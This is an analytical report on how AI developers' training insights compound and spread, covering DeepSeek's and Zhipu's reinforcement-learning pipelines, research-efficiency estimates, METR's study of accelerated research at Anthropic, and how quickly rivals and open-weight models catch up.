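Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested such predictions on other kinds of task. They fitted curves to 200 steps of GRPO training on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. The predictions held up well for mathematics but were less reliable for coding and planning, even when the training data included some coding problems.

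Cheng and colleagues also gave a Qwen model and one of Google's Gemma models the same mathematics training. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better while the other got worse. On BoxNet, a puzzle that neither had trained on, Qwen's success rate rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and Gemma's fell. A recipe that works on one base model can therefore have different side effects on the next. The base model also limits what reinforcement learning can achieve. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), V3's pretraining data contained a lot of mathematics and code, which let the base model produce plausible solutions that reinforcement learning could pick out and strengthen.

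### DeepSeek replaces a training stage

The order of training stages can change faster than the update rule. For V3.2, DeepSeek first used reinforcement learning to train specialist models for fields such as mathematics, programming and web search. These models generated training examples for a general model, which then went through one long stage of reinforcement learning on reasoning, agent tasks and human preferences. DeepSeek said that mixing the tasks balanced the model's skills and avoided the forgetting that often occurs when a model is trained on one subject after another.

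For V4, less than five months later, DeepSeek kept the specialists but replaced the whole mixed reinforcement-learning stage with on-policy distillation. The general model writes its own answers and learns from more than ten specialists. At each position in an answer, it learns to match the probabilities that the specialist in the relevant field gives to every possible next token. This provides much more information than a right-or-wrong score for the whole answer. DeepSeek said that distillation avoided a loss of performance common in mixed reinforcement learning, the method it had recently chosen to prevent forgetting.

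If someone had stolen the V3.2 recipe in December 2025, its final stage would have been outdated by April 2026, but its procedure for training the specialists would still have been close to current.

### Keeping generation, grading and training in step

Reinforcement learning needs more complicated software than pretraining because the model produces its own training data as it learns. A typical system, such as the one in *MintAct* (2026), which describes an agent for visual computer tasks, runs this loop:

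1. Generators, chips running the current model, write groups of answers. For agent tasks, they work through many steps in a simulated environment.
2. A grader scores each answer, for example by running tests on a program.
3. A queue holds the scored groups until the trainer needs them.
4. The trainer, on other chips, computes the advantages and updates the weights.
5. A synchroniser copies the new weights to the generators.

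In most of their experiments, Khatri and colleagues used 64 chips to generate answers and 16 to train the model. Many chips would sit idle if they all had to wait for the slowest answer before the next step, so developers run generation and training at the same time. In the fastest version that Khatri's team tested, generators receive new weights in the middle of an answer and continue it. The trainer pauses if it gets too many updates ahead of the generators, and a limit of eight updates worked best.

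Because of this overlap, some answers come from older weights and are a poorer guide to what the current model would do. The generators also use software built for speed, which can give slightly different probabilities from the trainer's software even when the weights are identical. If the generator gives a token a probability of 0.50 and the trainer gives it 0.51, the ratio ρ is 1.02 before any learning has happened. Higher precision in the last layer helped in Khatri's experiments because it reduced these differences.

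DeepSeek developed its own fixes. In a mixture-of-experts model, a tiny numerical difference between the generator and the trainer can send a token to different experts, so the trainer may adjust experts that took no part in writing the answer. DeepSeek's software records which experts the generator used and makes the trainer use the same ones. The company has done this since an update to V3 in March 2025 and calls it crucial for stable training. For V3.2, it also began discarding low-scoring answers that the current model would be very unlikely to write, since they can mislead training.

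DeepSeek built V4's post-training system on V3.2's, with the same answer-generating engine, and added parts for new demands:

- V4 can handle a million tokens, so its training records are much larger. The new system loads a small summary of each record first and fetches the bulky data only when the trainer needs it.
- On-policy distillation needs more than ten large teachers. The system keeps their weights in shared storage and loads them in turn.
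- DeepSeek's cluster can interrupt any job to make room for a more urgent one. If generators restarted their unfinished answers from the beginning, short answers would be more likely to survive, and the model would learn to write too briefly. V4's system saves every token as the model produces it and resumes from there.
- Agents need safe places to run programs. A new platform runs hundreds of thousands of these sandboxes at once and logs each command, so that an interrupted agent can continue without repeating its actions.

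V4 also has new low-level software that gives identical results in training and generation. This addresses the cause of the mismatch, so some of the earlier workarounds may become unnecessary.

Zhipu reused even more. For GLM-5, it kept its existing framework, slime, "rather than introducing new system components", according to *GLM-5* (2026). Developers can add new kinds of task to slime without changing the underlying system, and Zhipu did this for reasoning, agent work and distillation. Zhipu also sped up generation and added automatic recovery from failed servers.

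Both companies therefore carried a large codebase into the next generation and extended it. The code would be less useful to a rival with different chips or a different model design, but the lessons in it apply much more widely. For example, interruptions favour short answers, and a rival that didn't know this might not notice the bias for some time.

### Why tasks go stale

GRPO learns only from differences within a group. If all eight answers to a question are correct, each score equals the average and every advantage is zero. The same happens if all eight are wrong. For a model that succeeds with probability p, the chance that a group of n answers teaches nothing is

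pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Success rate on a task | Wasted groups of 8 | Wasted groups of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | Under 0.01% |
| 75% | 10% | 1% |
| 90% | 43% | 19% |
| 98% | 85% | 72% |

When a model's success rate on a set of tasks rises from 50% to 98%, a developer has to generate almost seven groups of eight answers for each useful group, meaning one that contains both right and wrong answers. Larger groups are wasted less often but take more compute to generate. Khatri and colleagues found that group sizes from 8 to 32 gave nearly the same learning curves when the total number of answers was fixed.

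Hard tasks can become more useful for training as models improve, before they become too easy. DeepSeek tested 50 of the synthetic agent tasks it had made for V3.2. An experimental version of the model solved 12%, and the best of the leading closed models solved 62%. If every task had exactly these success rates, 36% of groups of eight attempts would give the weaker model no training signal, compared with about 2% for the stronger one. A task that is too hard for today's model may therefore be worth keeping for its successor.

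A simulated environment can stay useful after its original tasks become too easy. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, report that specialist companies sell copies of popular websites on which AI agents can practise. A copy often costs about $20,000, and OpenAI has bought hundreds. Developers buy each copy once and reuse it for later models. If ordering a meal on a copied delivery site is too easy for a new model, for example, a developer can add a budget and several dietary requirements to the task. Companies also use records of earlier attempts in later training.

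### Does the skill of making tasks last longer?

DeepSeek made most of its agent tasks for V3.2 with automatic pipelines. For general tasks such as planning a trip, an AI agent first collects data and writes tools for searching it. It then proposes a simple task, along with a program that solves it and another that checks the answer. Once the solution passes the check, the agent makes the task harder and revises both programs, adding tools if needed. DeepSeek then trained V3.2 on these tasks and kept only those the model solved at least once in 100 attempts. This left 4,417 tasks in 1,827 environments.

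For web search, DeepSeek used a filter that depends even more directly on the model's current ability. One agent wrote questions from obscure facts it found online, and several others tried to answer them. DeepSeek kept a question only if a checking agent confirmed the reference answer and found every attempted answer wrong. A better model would answer more of the questions correctly, so the same filter would keep only the harder ones.

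A company can rerun either pipeline with its next model. The new model will probably propose harder tasks and write better checks, so the pipeline, like a procedure for writing synthetic text, may improve with little work from its designers. The finished tasks can't improve this way.

Real software projects are another source of tasks. Kourabi and Patel describe a public pipeline that turned 450,000 proposed code changes into 21,336 usable tasks. It accepts a change only if at least one test fails beforehand, all the failing tests pass afterwards and no other test breaks. Another method has a model plant bugs in working code. A developer can use both methods on the same project and plant harder bugs as models improve. The supply of good private code may matter more than either method, since Kourabi and Patel believe companies are buying failed start-ups partly for their code.

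The skill is harder to transfer to new subjects. DeepSeek's pipelines produce tasks that are hard to solve but easy to check, while much professional work is also hard to check. For medicine, law or finance, developers hire specialists to design tasks and write reference solutions and grading criteria. A company with an excellent coding pipeline would still need legal specialists to train a model on legal work.

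### What remains of RLHF

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expected early knowledge of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to be useful in every later model generation. In standard RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a separate reward model to predict which answer people will choose. The reward model scores each new answer with a single number, and developers use an algorithm called PPO to train the language model to produce higher-scoring answers. A penalty keeps the language model from drifting too far from its starting point.

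| Part of RLHF | What DeepSeek does now |
|---|---|
| People's choices between answers as the main signal | Uses automatic checks where it can, and written criteria with a small number of human judgements elsewhere |
| A separate reward model that gives one number | Dropped for V4, which judges answers itself |
| PPO with a critic | Replaced by GRPO |
| A penalty for drifting from the starting model | Kept for V3.2, but weak or absent in some fields, such as mathematics |
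| Generating answers, scoring them and reinforcing the best | Kept |

Automatic checks made the biggest difference. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek rewarded correct answers and the right format, without human examples or a model of human preferences. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* describes how the model learned to reconsider its steps and try other approaches. But R1-Zero's output mixed languages and was hard to read, so for R1, DeepSeek alternated reinforcement learning with training on chosen examples.

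Answers to many requests, such as one for a good short story, can't be checked automatically. For these, DeepSeek gave V3.2 a grader that judges each answer against criteria written for that request. It then trained V4 to grade its own answers, so that improvements in reasoning also improve the grading. DeepSeek reports better results from this than from the older approach, with far less human annotation. People still shape the rewards, but more of their work now goes into writing criteria and solutions than into choosing between answers.

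Early knowledge of RLHF would have been very valuable when companies were first turning text predictors into assistants, but it would have lost some of that value in later generations. By 2026 DeepSeek had replaced or weakened most of the method's specific parts, and its advance in reasoning used rewards that needed no human feedback. Other leading companies may have kept more of the original method. The basic loop of generating, scoring and reinforcing answers clearly lasted. A company that started early would also have had a head start on the software to run that loop, which it could have reused when automatic checks replaced human preferences.

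## Do the gains from successive insights compound?

A company's lead over its rivals widens only if its gains compound, either because successive gains multiply or because earlier insights make later ones easier to find. Researchers have directly tested whether gains multiply on small models, but the evidence on whether earlier insights make later ones easier to find is mostly indirect.

### Gains measured one at a time

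Researchers who estimate algorithmic progress usually assume that gains multiply. Gundlach and colleagues tested this on their small models. They had measured most changes by replacing one component of a modern Transformer at a time with its older version. Four changes separate their Modern Transformer from their Retro Transformer, and multiplying the individual gains predicts a combined gain of 3.55×. When they reverted all four at once, the measured gain was only 1.33×. From the LSTM to the modern Transformer, multiplication predicts a gain of 21.7×, but the measured gain was 7.9×.

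Almost all of the second shortfall comes from the same four changes, and its size depends on how the gains are measured. Curves fitted to models of many sizes give 1.33× for the four changes and 7.9× for the whole path. Individual training runs give 2.7× and 5.9×, and 2.7× is much closer to the predicted 3.55×. The step from the LSTM to the older Transformer would then be a gain of about 2.2×. Multiplying this by 3.55× would predict about 7.8× for the whole path, not far above 5.9×.

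Gundlach and colleagues explain the shortfall by comparing a model to a car. A Model T engine might work worse in a modern car than in a Model T because the other parts don't suit it, so someone who judged the modern engine by this swap would overrate it. Similarly, an old component may hurt performance more in a modern Transformer than it did in its original setting.

An invented example shows what this implies. Suppose a model needs these amounts of compute to reach a given performance:

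| Recipe | Compute needed |
|---|---|
| Neither technique | 40 |
| Technique A only | 30 |
| Technique B only | 20 |
| Both techniques | 10 |

Removing A from the full recipe doubles the compute needed, and removing B triples it. Multiplying these gains predicts a combined gain of 6×, but the actual gain is only 4×. Adding A alone to the old recipe gives a 1.33× gain, and adding B alone gives 2×. These multiply to 2.7×, so the prediction is now too low instead of too high. This reversal always happens with two techniques but need not happen with four. Even so, the MIT result is only weak evidence that new techniques add less and less to old ones, because it fits at least as well with techniques that work best together.

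In the example, the owner of both techniques would need twice as much compute without A, while a rival with the old recipe who stole only A would cut its compute by a quarter. In practice, the benefit of the optimiser Adam also depends on the model it is used with. Adam trains Transformers more efficiently than plain gradient descent, but most of the best LSTMs used plain gradient descent or another older method.

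The group's historical total of 3,360× already includes this correction. Multiplying the four gains in full would give about 9,000×.

### Better data and better recipes together

The experiment that compared public recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025 provides a second test. If its 12-fold gain from data and 3.7-fold gain from recipes compounded fully, the total would be about 44×. But when the researchers measured both changes together, they found a gain of 1.57× a year, or about 15× over six years. Their margin of error, from 1.49× to 1.65× a year, implies a total between about 11× and 20×. Using the central estimates, a developer who already had the 2025 data would need only about a fifth less compute after adopting the 2025 recipe.

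The researchers nevertheless describe the two kinds of gain as mostly independent. They trained all 49 combinations of seven recipes and seven datasets with about 3×10¹⁸ FLOPs each. They then predicted each benchmark score by adding a fixed number of points for the recipe and a fixed number for the dataset. These predictions explained 88% of the variance in the scores.

Both findings can be right, because benchmark points don't convert into compute at a constant rate. Suppose a new recipe adds 3 points, new data adds 6, and the two together add 9. To express these gains as compute, the researchers must find how far they could cut the improved model's compute budget before its score fell to the old level.

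The recipe adds 3 points to the score, the data adds 6, and together they add 9. If every tenfold cut in compute lowers the score by 6 points, the recipe is worth about a 3.2× increase in compute, the data 10× and the combination 32×, so the compute gains multiply. If the first tenfold cut lowers the score by 6 points but the score then falls twice as fast, the separate gains are still 3.2× and 10×. But a further cut of only 1.8× now removes the last 3 points of the combined gain, so the combination is worth about 18× and the compute gains no longer multiply, even though the points still add exactly.

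It isn't clear how much of the real gap between 15× and 44× is due to this. New data and new recipes may also help less in combination than their separate gains suggest. The overall fit could still explain 88% of the variance if so, because the newest pair is only one of 49 combinations and has little influence on it. The researchers also trained only one model for each combination, so some of the unexplained variance is noise.

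### A contest that measures every step in order

The modded-nanoGPT speed contest avoids the problem of separate measurements because each entrant starts from the previous winner's code. Keller Jordan started it in 2024, and Muon came out of it. Entrants try to train a small language model to a fixed loss on web text as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. The original program took 45 minutes. By mid-January 2025, after nineteen improvements, the record was just under three minutes, about 15 times as fast.

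Each step's gain is measured on top of all the earlier changes, so the gains multiply to the total by definition. No single step accounts for much of the total. The largest, a bundle of architectural changes in October 2024, cut the time from 22.3 to 15.2 minutes, a gain of 1.47×. Better learning rates with rotary encoding at the start gave about 1.43×, as did a faster way of handling attention in November. The switch to Muon gave 1.26×.

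The improvements also became smaller. The first four cut the time by about two-thirds, and the next seven cut the remaining time by about two-thirds again. The eight after that cut it by only about 40%.

Successful changes didn't simply accumulate, because entrants sometimes scaled back earlier winning ones. In December 2024 they added extra tables of learned vectors to the attention layers. Within two weeks they removed these tables from most of the layers and dropped one attention layer.

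Muon, which Moonshot and DeepSeek adopted, is the clearest case of a method that moved to much larger models. Jordan found that a model with 1.5 billion parameters reached a target benchmark score in 10 hours with Muon and 13.3 hours with AdamW. Much of the rest of the 15-fold gain was specific to the contest. Entrants are timed, so they benefit from newer software and lower numerical precision, which can save time without reducing the number of operations. The 15-fold figure is therefore not a compute-equivalent gain, and it gives no reason to expect the same factor on a flagship model.

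### Do discoveries make the next ones easier?

Earlier work helps later research. Rules such as muP let developers tune a large model using small ones. Zhipu could add new kinds of reinforcement-learning task to software it already had, and Ai2 could reuse most of an old data mixture when its datasets changed. Records of failed experiments also save a company from repeating them.

Records of large experiments may be especially useful. Gundlach and colleagues point out that some techniques might help large models but make small ones worse. A company that has tried such a technique at full size knows something a rival can't easily learn from small experiments.

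Some ideas also have to wait for other advances. Epoch AI suggests that training for reasoning and RLHF would probably have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2, but became very important for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Many improvements to model design since 2019 mattered mainly because they made larger training runs possible, by keeping training stable or stopping memory from running out. This let researchers test ideas that needed large models.

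However, researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first. Forecasters summarise the net effect with a number, r, called the returns to software research. Compute efficiency, A, is proportional to E^r, where E is the field's cumulative research effort, so doubling E multiplies A by 2^r.

| r | Effort needed to double efficiency | Effort needed to raise it eightfold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times the effort so far | 64 times |
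| 1 | 2 times | 8 times |
| 2 | 1.4 times | 2.8 times |

Even when r is 1, a research team of constant size makes slower and slower proportional progress, because each doubling takes as much work as everything before it. A field can keep up a steady rate only by expanding its effort.

Under this formula, a company's proportional lead shrinks if its rival does the same amount of new research. Suppose r is 1, and the company has done four units of research and its rival two, so the company is twice as efficient. If each does two more units in the next year, the lead falls to 6/4, or 1.5×, and after another year at that rate it falls to 1.33×. To keep its twofold lead, the company has to keep doing twice as much research as its rival. If the rival stole all the company's insights, it would catch up at once, but would then face the same harder problems as the company.

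If models do some of the research, the company with better models gets more of it done, so its lead can widen. In the extreme case, AI does all the research, and each doubling of its efficiency doubles the rate of work. If r is above 1, each doubling of efficiency requires less than twice the effort of the one before, so successive doublings take less and less time, whereas they take longer and longer if r is below 1.

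Existing estimates of r lie on both sides of 1. Epoch AI considers many of them too low because they assume that efficiency improves only 3× a year, while its own best guess is 10×. For the same growth in effort, the faster rate implies an r about twice as high. But Epoch also thinks the estimates attribute to research some gains that came from larger training budgets, since some techniques save more compute at larger scales. Correcting for this would lower r, and Epoch does not know which of the two corrections is larger.

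### What yearly estimates show

If insights made further insights much easier to find, efficiency might improve by a larger factor each year than the year before. Epoch AI has collected estimates of that yearly factor. Ho and colleagues published the best-known early estimate in 2024, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Ho and another group of co-authors, followed in 2025. Scher also published estimates that year, as did Whitfill, Snodin and Becker.

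| Estimate | Training covered | Efficiency gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | Mostly pretraining | 3× | 2× to 40× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, 2025 | Mostly pretraining | 6× | 2× to 50× |
| Scher, 2025 | Mostly pretraining | 20× | 2× to 200× |
| Epoch AI's best guess, 2026 | All training | 10× | 2× to 50× |

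The rise from 3× to 6× to 10× across Ho's two papers and Epoch AI's estimate is weak evidence of acceleration, because the ranges overlap almost completely and the estimates differ in method and in the training they cover. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives 6× with its main method and 10× and 20× with two others, so a change of method alone can shift the estimate as much as the supposed change over time. Epoch says progress may have sped up with the recent growth of post-training, but it doesn't know how fast progress was before.

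A constant yearly factor wouldn't show that insights make later insights easier to find, either. At 3× a year, each year's gain multiplies the last, but a growing workforce could produce that rate even as ideas became harder to find. Ho and colleagues also assumed a constant yearly factor when they fitted their 2024 model, so their estimate of its size isn't evidence that the factor was constant.

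The data are thin as well. One common method is to find models with similar capabilities and measure how quickly the compute needed to train them falls. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. Repeated every month for a year, that gain would multiply to 5¹², or more than 200 million. The 2024 estimate has a different weakness because it treats all developers as having equally good methods at any given time. Whitfill has argued that the true growth rate could therefore be as much as nine times slower than the estimate.

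Distillation can also make progress look like a series of new insights when much of it comes from an older model. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's capabilities with about 3% of its training compute, not counting the compute that went into the larger model. Earlier work helped through a finished model rather than a training technique. Distillation also reduces the compute needed to reach an existing level of capability without raising the highest level that developers can reach with the same maximum budget.

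Controlled experiments give lower figures. The MIT group's total corresponds to about 2.1× a year between 2012 and 2023, and the comparison of recipes and datasets gave 1.57×. Both leave out reinforcement learning and anything companies have kept secret, so they don't refute an estimate of 10×. But neither gives any sign that the yearly factor is rising.

### Has AI begun to speed up the search?

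The best evidence of acceleration comes from METR's study of Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic also gave them measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, and forecasts for a future model.

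METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure was nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The public part of its case relies on Anthropic's combined capability index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that an earlier estimate, which included fewer of Anthropic's internal models, was about 1.7.

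The estimate depends on the data and method used. Different ways of analysing the benchmarks give results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers lowers the figure to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports METR's two possible explanations for that drop, which are that the index may have understated the scores of Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to more complex work.

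METR tentatively judges that AI assistance causes about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, but thinks other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. It saw no strong diminishing returns and no bottleneck that would clearly prevent further acceleration. Outsiders can't check most of this reasoning, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks and the grounds for the 80% figure. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

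If the twofold figure is right, AI must be speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, sets out the argument. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the redacted evidence. The argument has three steps:

1. Capabilities depend on training compute as well as on better methods. Suppose each used to supply half of all progress. If compute keeps growing at the old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the total. If methods used to supply two-thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.
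2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and compute for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, progress is proportional to the square root of each. With experiment compute unchanged, research work has to rise by the square of the desired speed-up, or about 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Maintaining the new pace after several months therefore takes still more work, perhaps 10 times the amount without AI.

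Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about 12 times. Kwa (2026), also at METR, instead used Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa calculates that, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' effective output. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

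The second step in Cotra's argument is open to challenge, because Anthropic probably increased its experiment compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more chips for experiments. In Tadepalli's model, progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Speeding up the search for better methods by 2.5 times therefore takes about 5.3 times as much research labour if experiment compute stays the same, but only 2.5 times as much of each if both grow together. Tadepalli concludes that if both grew, AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration. This doesn't contradict METR's finding about training compute, because the chips used to test ideas are a separate input from those used to train the final model.

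Neither account shows how much Anthropic's earlier insights helped it find later ones. AI assistance could double the pace just by letting the company test more ideas, even if each new idea were harder to find than the last. The company's old techniques would then have contributed mainly by producing a model good enough to help. A rival that stole the techniques would need to train such a model to get the same help, unless it already had access to one as good. Anyone can pay to use the Claude models Anthropic has released, so the company's exclusive advantage in research assistance comes from its unreleased models and from how much computing power it can devote to running them.

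## How long does an insight stay exclusive?

A technique that improves every model a company trains gives the company no lead if rivals have it too. For RAND, an insight's shelf life depends partly on how long it takes someone else to discover it. Rivals can also read about a technique in a paper, hire someone who knows it, work it out from a product's behaviour or steal it. They often learn it through several of these routes, as they did with reasoning models.

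### From o1 to R1

OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. The model worked through a long chain of reasoning before answering, and it did much better at mathematics and programming than earlier models. OpenAI hid the full reasoning from users and did not publish its training method. But it revealed the main idea in its announcement. The model had learned to reason through large-scale reinforcement learning, and it improved with more training and more time to think.

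By late November, DeepSeek had previewed its own reasoning model, which beat o1-preview on mathematics tests. On 20 January 2025, 130 days after o1-preview came out, it released the finished model, R1, with its weights and a paper explaining the method. In DeepSeek's tests, R1 beat OpenAI's full o1 model on 5 of 11 benchmarks, according to *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*. Moonshot described a similarly trained model, Kimi k1.5, within days.

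Outsiders can't tell whether DeepSeek found OpenAI's method or a different way to get a similar result, because only DeepSeek has published its method. AP News' *Did DeepSeek copy ChatGPT to make new AI chatbot?* (2025) reported that OpenAI and President Trump's top AI adviser suggested DeepSeek had copied ChatGPT, but neither disclosed specific evidence. DeepSeek denied copying. In Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at the AI company Hugging Face, said that other laboratories' attempts to replicate DeepSeek's R1 model suggest its training method works without OpenAI's examples.

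Some copied text may still have helped DeepSeek, because reinforcement learning depends on a good base model. DeepSeek acknowledges that its base model's web training data could have included outputs from OpenAI's or other companies' models, according to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*. So DeepSeek probably had its own working method, but applied it to a base model that may have learned a little from rivals' models.

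OpenAI had the method before it had a product, so its lead in knowledge lasted longer than 130 days, but the launch revealed the central idea. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use reasoning models as their example of an insight that outsiders can easily notice and reverse-engineer, unlike a training trick that leaves no obvious trace. Keeping a method secret also doesn't stop a rival from publishing an equivalent, as DeepSeek later did in a paper that made a working version available to everyone.

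### Staff moves and theft

Researchers often move between direct competitors. In June 2026, Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the Transformer who helped lead Google's Gemini models, left for OpenAI. Within a day, John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, left for Anthropic.

*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports figures from Zeki Data, a British company that tracked 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten firms. Of those who had left Google DeepMind in the previous 12 months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. About a fifth of all the leavers specialised in language models or models that also handle images and sound. Know-how could have moved with any of these people, but nobody outside the companies knows how much did.

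Sometimes a company buys the know-how and the people together. In May 2026, Google DeepMind agreed to pay about $100 million to license technology from a start-up, Contextual AI, and hire more than 20 of its researchers, including its chief executive, according to Bloomberg's *Google Hires Staff From AI Startup Contextual In Licensing Deal* (2026). The licence gave Google the start-up's own technology, so it didn't have to find a substitute. Google's decision to hire the researchers as well suggests that the licence would have been worth less without them.

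Thieves can also get insights through people. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted thought that attacks exploiting employees and careless procedures were highly feasible for every class of attacker, including the weakest, which is roughly one person with a few days and $1,000. Six of the 44 attack methods in RAND's catalogue apply specifically to insights, mainly because people can pass insights on in conversation.

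Larger bodies of know-how usually leave a company as files. Over about a year, Google engineer Linwei Ding copied hundreds of files about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres. US prosecutors charged him with stealing trade secrets in March 2024, and a jury convicted him in January 2026.

### Ideas that fit in a sentence

An insight's size affects how easily it spreads. Participants in RAND's workshop thought someone could reveal the Transformer's attention mechanism in an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. A complete training pipeline, by contrast, can take tens of thousands of lines of code. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to protect, so some of the most valuable ideas are among the easiest to leak.

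Reasoning models rest on a simple idea, which is to reward a model for correct answers and let it think for longer. Making this work over a very long training run takes much more knowledge. Khatri and colleagues did not publish their recipe for such runs until months after R1. A company that had privately worked out such a recipe in 2024 could have kept that part of its lead after everyone knew the basic idea.

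Skill at combining techniques is hard to copy for the same reason. Wendy Chang, an analyst at the Mercator Institute for China Studies, says in *How Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek Made a Model that Rivals OpenAI* that many of DeepSeek's efficiency methods weren't new, and that combining them successfully was the remarkable feat. Even a public technique can spread slowly. Keller Jordan and colleagues published Muon in 2024, but DeepSeek didn't release a flagship model that used it until April 2026.

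Publishing a model's weights also leaves a lot of know-how private. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the full recipe for its training data. DeepSeek's rivals can inspect its attention layers, but they can't reconstruct its data filters from the published weights.

Some methods depend on things a rival can't copy. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), a set of predictions in an AI research newsletter, suggests that companies with closed models may pull ahead by applying reinforcement learning directly to user feedback. Anyone can understand this idea, but a company without many users would have little feedback to learn from.

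### What companies' precautions suggest

Google DeepMind's rules on papers and departing staff give a rough idea of how long it thinks its know-how stays valuable. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that the lab had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. An excerpt on the technology news site Slashdot quotes a DeepMind researcher: "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now." Nolan described the embargo again in August 2026 and did not report that it had been relaxed.

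Google DeepMind also keeps paying some departing employees their salaries while non-compete agreements bar them from the industry. According to heise online's *Google pays AI employees to do nothing for a year*, former staff told Business Insider in 2025 that six-month non-competes were common, including for some people who had worked on Gemini, and that senior researchers had agreed to a full year.

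A company gains little by paying researchers to stay at home once their knowledge is out of date, so these periods suggest that much of what a typical researcher knows loses a good part of its competitive value within six to twelve months. But companies have other reasons to keep the periods short, since each extra month costs another month's salary and courts may refuse to enforce a very long restriction. California bars most non-compete clauses, so Google can't rely on them to hold back staff at its headquarters.

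The embargo has a different limitation as evidence, because it covers only papers that the company is willing to publish eventually. The researcher's remark about the Transformer suggests that Google DeepMind might hold back its most important ideas for much longer than six months. Longer secrecy could make hiring harder, because many researchers want to publish. Zeki's researchers think the tighter rules may have weakened one of the laboratory's main attractions. Its share of the research and advanced-engineering hires that Zeki counted in Europe, the Middle East and Africa fell from almost half in 2022–23 to less than a fifth in 2025–26. Competitors' offers of high pay and equity also contributed to the fall.

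Anthropic's redactions from METR's report show what kinds of knowledge the company considers useful to competitors. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, while METR kept the right to disclose any removals and whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

Some of what METR saw, such as training measurements and forecasts for a future model, could help a rival even without revealing any technique. For example, a company that learned which stage of training gave a competitor the largest gains could move its own researchers to that stage. But the redactions have no expiry date, so they are little help in judging how long Anthropic expects the information to stay valuable. Redacting text also costs Anthropic little, so it is weaker evidence of the information's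 value than paying a year's salary. A month later, the company chose to disclose how little compute most of its 2026 models had needed, despite the expected harm to its competitive advantage.

### How far open-weight models trail

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, provide a broader measure of how quickly competitors catch up. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted the days between a publicly available proprietary model first reaching a major open model's score and the open model's weights becoming public. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 reached its level. No better open model was available by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days.

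This method tends to make the lag look short. If an open model's score falls between two proprietary records, the method counts the lag from the later one. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, has a lag of 71 days, counted from the release of OpenAI's GPT-4o. But the research firm SemiAnalysis, using a different set of tests, credits DeepSeek V3 with matching GPT-4o, and V3 came out more than seven months after GPT-4o.

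Other estimates cover different skills. Epoch AI uses an index that combines many benchmarks, while Mozilla uses METR's data on the length of tasks models can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers cybersecurity, where Zhipu's GLM-5.3 was the best open model. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on public benchmarks and private ones, whose questions developers can't see.

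| Estimate | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 130 days |
| Raschka | Kimi K3, 2026 | 95 days |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | 64 days |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo, December 2026 | 175 days |
| Epoch AI | Average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | About 4.4 months |
| Barry | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Nine public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
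| *How far behind are open models?* | Eight private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

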